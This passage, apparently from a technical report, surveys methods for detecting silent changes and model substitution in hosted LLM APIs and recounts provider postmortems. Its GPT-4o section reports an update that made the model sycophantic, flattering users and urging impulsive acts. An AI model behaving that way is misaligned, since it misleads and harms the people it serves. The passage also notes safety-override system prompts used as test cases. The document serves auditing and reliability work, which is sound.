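If the tokens tie, g is 0 and p is 50%. Suppose an update then moves the scores apart by 0.01. At temperature 1, p rises only to 50.25%, and a tester would need over 300,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At temperature 0.001, p rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to split evenly between two answers now gives the same one almost every time.

More generally, if an update moves the gap by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p) × δ/T. The random variation in a single draw has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the signal relative to the noise:

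√(p(1 − p)) × δ/T.

For a tie this is δ/(2T), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T grows, so the signal disappears. At low temperatures, tied prompts are therefore extremely sensitive to changes in the model, while ordinary prompts are almost useless for detecting them.

Rounding can make two nearly equal token scores identical, although in theory exact ties should almost never happen, because a score can take any value. Rounding also varies between requests, so the higher-scoring token may change from one request to the next, even at temperature zero.

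To find these prompts, B3IT sends many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a baseline. At every later check, it collects three new answers to each of five prompts and measures how much they differ from the baseline.

Three answers are too few to judge a single prompt. If two tokens are still evenly tied, the chance that three draws all agree is 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so a quarter of the checks would wrongly suggest that the tie had broken. With five prompts, the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% if one unanimous result is enough for an alarm. If all five must be unanimous, the rate falls to 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. That is about one false alarm every three years with daily checks, or eight or nine a year with hourly checks.

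Uneven ties are riskier. When one token wins 70% of the time, three draws agree 37% of the time, and five such prompts would all be unanimous in about 0.7% of checks. The calculation also assumes that answers are independent, but requests sent in the same second may meet the same server conditions and so agree more often, which is a reason to space them out.

In its experiments, B3IT averaged the distance from the baseline across the five prompts instead of requiring unanimity. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, it reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, this time run at temperature zero, reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. That was far better than in the earlier comparison, where random sampling at temperature 1 probably caused much of its poor result. However, a customer whose application runs at temperature 1 may also want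 to know about changes that appear only at that temperature.

Trying 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints turned up at least one border input on 73% of them. With 2,000 prompts, and extra spending on models that reason before they answer, this rose to 78%, though only 69% had the five that the method prefers. Border inputs for one model were hardly more likely than other prompts to work on a different model. A customer therefore has to search for new ones after a major change, but the search is cheap, since setting up an endpoint cost less than half a cent on average.

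As the temperature falls towards zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but many endpoints deviate from that limit at exactly zero. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls this a mystery and suspects that providers treat temperature zero as a special case. If so, a test at zero might miss a fault in the software that handles other temperatures.

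### Building up evidence from fixed prompts

Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoids the search by using the same prompts for every endpoint. It sends 800 short requests, several for each prompt, and converts the first token of every answer into a list of numbers. Together these form what the researchers call a fingerprint. The system compares two fingerprints by energy distance, which for each prompt is

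2 × average distance(old, new) − average distance(old, old) − average distance(new, new).

If the average distance is 0.60 between old and new answers, 0.50 among old ones and 0.54 among new ones, the result is 2 × 0.60 − (0.50 + 0.54) = 0.16. If the old and new answers come from the same distribution, the result is zero apart from sampling noise. The system adds the results for all the prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

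The method takes a new fingerprint every few hours and compares it with the baseline. It uses e-values to combine the evidence from all the comparisons so far, so several weak signs of change can trigger an alarm. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline. Because the baseline stays fixed until then, a model that changes in many small steps will eventually differ from it enough to trigger an alarm.

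A fixed baseline also makes the comparisons dependent on one another, because if the first fingerprint is unusual by chance, every later comparison will look slightly suspicious. Multiplying their e-values as if they were independent would overstate the evidence. Averaging the e-values is safe despite the dependence, but slower to raise an alarm. Leshin and colleagues do not state which rule they use.

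Leshin and colleagues tested the system by changing a model on their own server while it took a fingerprint every hour. It detected each of four changes on the next fingerprint: a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and quantization to 8 bits. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the alarm came only after 18 fingerprints, which would take three days at one every four hours. They reported no false alarms, but five short experiments can't establish a low false-alarm rate.

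The 800 requests also make this method more expensive than the one-token methods. If each request used 20 input tokens and 10 output tokens at GPT-4.1's prices, a fingerprint would cost about 14 cents, and six a day would cost about $315 a year. That cost may be reasonable for one important endpoint, especially if border inputs are hard to find on it.

### How often commercial models change

The largest published field study used log probability tracking. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Hourly tests at a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 227 false alarms a day, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's 24 answers with the previous day's, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that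 the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint followed for one year, or two followed for six months each.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 14 |
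| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 42.8 | 189 |

On average, an endpoint went a little over a year between suspected changes. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37, partly because the study mostly followed providers that host such models. But the rates also differed. OpenAI and xAI together had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years, while the other providers had 36 in 33.1. This may surprise customers who choose an open-weight model for its stability. Published weights stay the same, but a provider can change how it runs them or replace the model.

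The count of zero for OpenAI is fairly strong evidence that large changes were rarer there, because its endpoints would have had about six at the overall rate. If changes occur independently, zero in 6.9 endpoint-years is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. The result applies only to endpoints that OpenAI ran itself, and one of the changes at Azure affected OpenAI's GPT-4o.

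It is also compatible with the many server labels that Ristea and Mavroudis later collected from OpenAI. A provider that constantly rotates requests among slightly different servers produces steady variation, which the rule based on 12 standard deviations treats as normal. The rule would also miss small updates and changes introduced so gradually that no day differed much from the one before.

Chauvin and colleagues found changes more often using B3IT. They checked 53 inexpensive endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted eight changes that lasted at least four days, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. The higher rate does not show that models changed more often in 2026, because the two studies followed different endpoints, used different rules and ran for very different lengths of time.

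One of the eight changes matches a public record. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model twice the size. It had announced this in its changelog, but a customer's program would have kept running under the old name. Two other changes affected a DeepSeek model at different providers, soon after Together AI replaced the same model on its own service. Customers can get some protection for free by reading their providers' changelogs.

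Nobody has confirmed most of the other changes. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about changes the researchers had detected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without a record of the actual changes, the researchers can't calculate how many of their alarms were false or how many real changes they missed, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

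In one confirmed case, in December 2025, Stability Monitor signalled a change at the provider Parasail, whose staff explained that they had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. A month earlier, Leshin and colleagues had used it to compare providers of the model Kimi K2. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the company that made the model, showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm. A mixture of servers whose proportions keep shifting would give the same result, and DeepInfra probably did not install a new model every few hours. When an endpoint runs on such a mixture, the count of "changes" measures how inconsistent it is.

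Some reports of silent changes rest on much less evidence. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which gpt-4o-2024-08-06 evaluated other AI agents. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and eight identical runs in June showed none. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The statistics leave little doubt that the results differed, but they don't show what caused the difference. An effect of exactly zero in all eight runs might also come from a fault, such as the experiment's software failing to read replies after their format changed. A cheap daily test of the endpoint during those weeks would have helped decide between these explanations.

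### What the tests miss

Log probability tracking is the cheapest method, but most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tested don't support it. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. At 16 tokens per request, the yearly cost would rise from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still low enough for the method to be practical.

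Models that reason before they answer are a bigger problem because the first token the customer sees may come after hundreds of tokens of reasoning, which the customer usually has to pay for. B3IT can use the first word of the reasoning if the provider shows it, but the method failed on two endpoints on Amazon's service where the reasoning was completely hidden. Stability Monitor uses the first token of the answer instead, which works on more endpoints but may reveal less about the model. In the experiment with harmful medical advice described earlier, Kaplan found that the model's internal activity shifted steadily as the share of harmful training data grew, while its answers after reasoning hardly changed until that share reached 90%.

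A test of the first token can also miss changes that appear only later in an answer. For example, a provider might save money at busy times by making the model stop sooner, which would leave the first token unchanged. Customers who depend on long answers can also track average answer length at no extra cost, because their own traffic already contains the data.

Some changes affect only part of the traffic. If 5% of requests go to a faulty server, a check with 15 requests has a 46% chance of missing that server entirely, and one odd answer among 15 is easy to dismiss as noise. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a newer method from the Chinese company Tencent, measure such intermittent faults separately from lasting ones. For lasting differences, they send the same prompts many times, count the answers and compare the frequencies with those of a trusted copy of the model. For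 intermittent ones, they have the endpoint write passages of 500 tokens and use the trusted copy to calculate how surprising each token is:

surprise = −log p(token) − H.

Here p is the probability that the trusted copy gives the token, and H is the average value of −log p if the copy had written the token itself. If the endpoint matches the copy, the surprise averages zero over a long passage. The researchers repeat this 20 times for each endpoint and report the most extreme passages as well as the typical ones, because an average could hide a server that is only occasionally faulty. The endpoint only has to return text, but the customer needs a trusted copy that returns log probabilities, and having one is usually practical only for open-weight models.

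A provider could hide a change by recognising test prompts and sending them to the old model. A single "x" sent every hour would be easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues doubt that many providers would take the risk, since being caught doing this would embarrass them more than an undisclosed update would. Customers can make their tests harder to recognise by using ordinary-looking prompts. These cost a little more, but in the TinyChange tests, prompts of about 33 tokens detected changes slightly better than "x" did.

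Every method that compares an endpoint with its own past needs a stable period as its baseline. *KBF* (2026) points out that relays, which forward requests to other providers, may switch providers so often that no stable period exists. A customer of such a relay can instead compare it with a trusted copy of the model or buy directly from one provider.

Even a correct alarm reveals little about what happened because, as Wu and colleagues stress, text alone can't prove which part of the service changed or whether anyone intended it. Replacing a broken machine at Parasail and replacing a whole model at Together AI both triggered alarms, though the second change was far more likely to affect customers' work. The most sensitive tests will detect many harmless changes, so a customer should use them to decide when to run a more expensive test of quality, and should not switch providers because of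 an alarm alone.

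## Checking which third-party model is being served and whether a change matters

After a change-detection test raises an alarm, a customer still has to find out whether the endpoint is serving the model they pay for and whether the change affects their work. These are separate questions, because even an openly announced new version may break a particular application.

### Comparing an endpoint with an authentic copy

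If a model's weights are public, the customer can run an authentic copy and compare its answers with the endpoint's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with one request to the endpoint per prompt.

For each prompt, the customer collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the copy, then uses the copy to score them all. At each position in an answer, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer containing only top-ranked tokens scores 0, and less probable tokens raise the score.

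The customer then calculates what share of the copy's answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, splitting ties at random. If 30 of the 100 do, the endpoint's rank is 0.30. When the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A different model that often picks words the copy finds improbable will produce ranks bunched near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the ranks from n prompts are from an even spread:

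ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²,

where rᵢ is the ith lowest rank. With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of 0.02, while ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. With many prompts, an endpoint that serves the right model exceeds about 0.46 in only 5% of tests.

The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the customer sends each one only once, so the test looks like ordinary traffic. Many other identity tests are easy to spot. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of the prompts from several such tests while mistaking 1% of real user requests for test prompts.

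Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anything from none to all of their requests to a substitute model, and averaged each test's power over those proportions. The average includes cases with very little substitution, so even an excellent test would score below 100%. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test averaged 39%, 64% and 59%, and maximum mean discrepancy averaged 21%, 63% and 50%. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of these models. The rank test was best at detecting hidden system prompts designed to override a model's safety training, averaging 86% to 90%.

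On one commercial endpoint for a Mistral model, the maximum mean discrepancy test signalled a difference every time, while the rank test did so only 19% of the time. The endpoint was leaving out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the maximum mean discrepancy test's rate fell to 21%. Few customers would care about a missing space, but a test that compares text position by position can't distinguish it from a new model.

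### When no authentic copy exists

Only the companies that make GPT-6 and Claude can run copies of these models, so a customer who buys them through a relay can use the maker's own service as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheap test of this kind. The customer repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the frequencies of their choices reveal differences between them.

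The tester asks the official service each of five questions 1,000 times and stores the counts, then asks the relay each question 50 times. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts for each question. It adds up

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

over all the options and both services, where the expected counts assume that the two services have the same preferences. Suppose the official service chose A 600 times and B 400 times, and the relay chose A 15 times and B 35 times. The result is 17.7, which would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

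The method then combines the five p-values, giving the most weight to the smallest. Four p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.001 combine to about 0.005, so one question can reveal a difference even if the other four show none. In a detailed analysis of four models, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus at most 96 cents to collect the reference answers.

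Those results come from known models that the researchers swapped on purpose, and from relays that did not change the settings. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but changed its system prompt or sampling settings, the test often signalled a difference, and it did so every time for GPT-6 Sol under the most intrusive changes. A relay that adds its own instructions could therefore fail the test even if it serves the model it advertises.

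Live relays give messier results. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price differed detectably from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if price made no difference. Some differences were too big to dismiss, though. The model that one cheaper relay sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 70% of the questions correctly, while the official model answered 99%.

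The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven verdicts changed. Some relays may have changed what they served, but the researchers didn't measure how often verdicts change by chance. A pass is also weak evidence that a relay serves only the model it claims to. In simulations that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. This rose to 78% when Luna supplied half the answers.

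Wu and colleagues also found problems unrelated to the model's identity. Four relays returned calls to software tools that the request had forbidden. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens.

An earlier audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found 187 academic papers that had used 17 unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues examined three of these resellers closely, and 11 of the 24 endpoints they checked failed an identity test. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A low score shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official model, but the researchers counted an endpoint as evidence of substitution only if its answers matched another specific model.

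Long conversations can also cause false accusations, because a model's answers depend on what came before. Tian asked models for random choices late in a conversation and compared the answers with a reference from fresh conversations. This wrongly flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of sessions and the genuine Gemma in all of them. To fix this, Tian sent the same conversation to the official service several times and ranked the relay's reply among the official ones. Over four turns, this needed 16 official replies, which cost about 45 cents for Sonnet. The method raised false alarms in 5.6% of sessions and detected 81% of the substitutions.

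None of these methods helps a customer who doubts the maker's own service, because there is nothing independent to compare it with. The customer can show that the endpoint has changed since last month, but not that it was serving the advertised model then. Signed responses from protected hardware could in principle show which model is running, but only if the provider agrees to supply them. Most customers will learn more by testing whether the change affects their work.

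### Testing one behaviour for a shift

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that checks one behaviour at a time, such as toxicity or translation quality. The tester gives the same prompts to the old and new versions, a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, and the tester compares the scores. A customer who expects to lose access to the old version can save its answers in advance.

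The test is a series of bets, like the e-values described earlier for live data. A small neural network learns from the prompts so far to convert a score into a number φ, which is higher for scores typical of the old version. Each new prompt then multiplies the tester's imaginary dollar by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε.

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest difference between versions that the tester will accept. If the real difference is within the tolerance, φ(old score) − φ(new score) averages at most ε. The top line then averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the bets make no money on average. The alarm again comes at $20.

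Suppose φ is 0.1 for every old answer and −0.1 for every new one. With no tolerance, each prompt multiplies the money by 1.2, and the alarm comes after 17 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.076, the highest Richter and colleagues tried, the alarm comes after 29.

A tolerance of 0.076 means little by itself, so the researchers based the tolerance on differences that a user already accepts. For a strict toxicity test, they set the tolerance, ε, at 0.0038, the measured difference between Llama 3 and the same model with other sampling settings. For translation, they used 0.0072, the difference between prompts with and without worked examples.

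In most of the experiments, the test needed hundreds of prompts. The researchers trained away the safety behaviour of three small models and saved ten versions of each during this training. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for the more altered ones. False alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. When the researchers replaced Llama 3 with a model built for many languages, the translation test signalled a change in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. The toxicity tests took prompts in batches of 100, so they needed at least 100.

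Testing only what an update was meant to change can miss harmful side effects. For example, training Llama 3 further on ordinary language tasks made its answers more toxic. The worst of these versions, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

The method needs a program that can score the behaviour, which is hard to build for something like deception. The method will also miss a fault that appears only with a rare trigger. An alarm doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. In the translation experiment, the multilingual model set off the alarm because it translated better.

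### Changed behaviour and lost ability

This distinction was central to an early dispute about silent updates. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks and found large changes in some scores. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that people were mistaking a change in behaviour for a loss of ability.

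It's easy to mistake a change in how a model answers for a change in its ability. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to all of them is yes. A model that can't do the task but tends to say yes will score close to 100%. If an update makes it tend to say no, its score will fall close to zero, even though it could never do the task. A test with equal numbers of both answers would give about 50% each time. The format of a model's answers can also distort its scores. Richter and colleagues noticed that Llama 3 sometimes added unnecessary English text to its translations, which may have lowered its scores.

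However, a change in behaviour can harm a customer as much as a loss of ability. If a program copies the model's output straight into a Spanish web page, the extra English is a fault even if the translation is good. The main reason to find out which kind of change has occurred is that the repairs differ. A new instruction may fix the format, but it probably won't restore a lost skill.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) used 20 models to review papers submitted to a 2027 machine-learning conference. The share of papers that Claude Opus would accept fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version, and Gemini's fell by 53. Running the same version again changed the verdict on five papers at most. The study doesn't show which version judged better, because it took place before the conference made its decisions. But the change matters because anyone who had set a pass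 mark using the old version would have had to set it again.

### What providers promise

Providers now publish fairly detailed promises about when they will withdraw a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, which also gives most active models an earliest retirement date, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after launch. Kim (2026) reports in *When the Model Retires* that Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for its generally available Gemini models.

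OpenAI and Microsoft both make exceptions to these promises, allowing themselves to move faster for reasons such as security or compliance. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period on its deprecation page, and a thread on its community forum includes a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice".

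Longer notice seems to help developers replace a model before it is shut down. Kim matched model replacements in public code to the retirement dates of the old models. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the replacements came after the shutdown, compared with 13% for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since moving off that interface meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead.

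All these promises are about how long a model remains available. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises on its retirement page that a model will behave the same way until it is retired.

### Drift-audit records

Published research has the same problem as commercial software, because a result obtained from a hosted model may not be repeatable a year later. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, proposes requiring a drift-audit record in papers whose main claims depend on such models. The record would contain a few short probes, a machine-readable description of the model and settings, and a script that reruns the probes. If someone later fails to reproduce a result, running the script can show whether the model has changed.

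The rule would have helped with the papers that used unofficial resellers, because readers could have seen which endpoint produced the results. But once a provider shuts a model down, readers can't run the script or repeat the experiment on it, even with a record of what was used. A few probes of format or refusals may also pass even though the behaviour behind the paper's main result has changed. Authors would have to do extra work, and reviewers would have to check it or the rule would become a formality. Describing the model and settings takes almost no effort and seems worth requiring. The case for compulsory probes is weaker until someone shows that their results often explain failed replications.

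### A procedure for customers

A customer should first pin the model, which means requesting a fixed version instead of a name that the provider can redirect. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts gpt-4o, which may move to a newer version, with gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which should not. Google also offers names that automatically move to each new stable version. Pinning prevents these planned changes but not unannounced ones, so a pinned model still needs tests.

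The customer should also log each request with its settings, exact model name, time, answer and token counts, as far as privacy rules allow. With token counts, customers could have caught the relays that reported extra input. The log should include settings because providers can withdraw them. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in its October 2026 interface, so the method based on tied tokens, which needs a temperature near zero, won't work there as designed.

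A cheap change-detection test can then run every hour or every day. After an alarm, the customer runs the paired task test described earlier, using saved answers if the old version is no longer available. Anyone who buys through a relay should also run an identity test. Chishti recommends writing down in advance the requirements and minimum score for each category of task. This makes a bad result harder to explain away.

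Someone should also read old and new answers side by side, without knowing which is which. Reading reveals faults that no score was designed to measure, and it doesn't have to take long. If a new fault affects 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

Finally, the customer needs an alternative model that has already passed the same task tests, which few seem to have. Kim estimates that 82% of the replacements in public code came after the old model had shut down, typically by more than a month. That figure overstates the damage, since only 40% of the late changes that coders checked clearly repaired something broken. Only about 3% of the projects already had software that made it easy to switch models, and Kim found that these were almost as likely to be late as the rest. Switching quickly is of little use if nobody has checked that the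 alternative can do the job, so the customer should rerun the task tests on it whenever either model or the task changes.

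## Three cases in which people noticed what automated tests had missed

Providers can test their models more thoroughly than customers can, because they have the old versions, the logs and the servers. Users have still noticed faults that the providers' tests had missed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such cases.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

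The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably worsened the problem, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users react to different versions, and the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Expert staff then talked to the model at length, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had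 discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

OpenAI decided to trust the good results over the testers' unease. Software developer Willison (2025) calls this the biggest mistake of the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the company's account. The release reached all users on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

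The A/B test in this case also relied on human judgement, but it had the same weakness as Cursor's live comparisons, because it measured something very close to what the training had rewarded.

OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so this one bad outcome doesn't show that it should have listened to them. Suppose one update in ten is bad and testers object to 80% of the bad ones. If they also object to 40% of the good ones, an update they object to has only an 18% chance of being bad. If they object to 5% of the good ones, the chance is 64%. A company can estimate these rates by recording its testers' opinions before each launch and later comparing them with how the update turned out. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over a behaviour problem even if the only evidence is qualitative.

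### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the systems that ran its Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when the company's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

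Users' follow-up messages usually went to the same server as their first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. These servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

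The third fault also dates from 25 or 26 August, when engineers improved the code that chooses each token and, as part of that change, removed a workaround from December 2024. They believed they had fixed the problem the workaround was for, but it had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip. With the workaround gone, the servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

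Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, once the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect the jump with that day's traffic change. They stopped the corrupted text on 2 September. On 4 September they corrected the routing and reversed the change in token selection for Claude Haiku 3.5. They reversed it for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the fault. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

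Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users described. The company blames this partly on noisy tests and partly on Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. The first fault, the misrouting, also initially affected too few requests to change an average score much. Even if all of the misrouted 0.8% had failed, a score of 80% would have fallen only to 79.4%, a much smaller drop than the 3-point fall discussed earlier. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems to catch errors such as the misrouting.

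Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers could try to reproduce a problem from a conversation submitted with the feedback button, but they had little to examine in an angry post about Claude getting worse. Few users would want Anthropic to drop these limits, so the company depends on people sending in specific examples.

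### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the third case, the faults were in Claude Code, the program that surrounds the model and controls what the model reads and how long it reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests had therefore detected the loss, but the company misjudged how much users would mind it. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the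 default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

A bug followed on 26 March. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the program deleted it at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The bug probably also made customers reach their usage limits sooner.

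This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

The last change, on 16 April, instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. An automated test found this fault, but engineers ran it only because they were already investigating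 complaints.

To check whether an automatic code reviewer could have caught the deleted-reasoning bug, Anthropic also gave two models the code changes that had introduced it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the other code repositories it needed, while Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false warnings either model gave. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the bug was introduced.

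### The analysis of 6,852 session logs

Some users had gathered evidence of their own. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted a long analysis of Claude Code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Laurenzo wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. A full copy of the analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), appears under another username. Claude wrote the text from the user's logs, and a closing note credits someone called Ben with building the analysis tools.

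The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 uses of tools between 30 January and 1 April. It divides most of that time into three periods:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool uses | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

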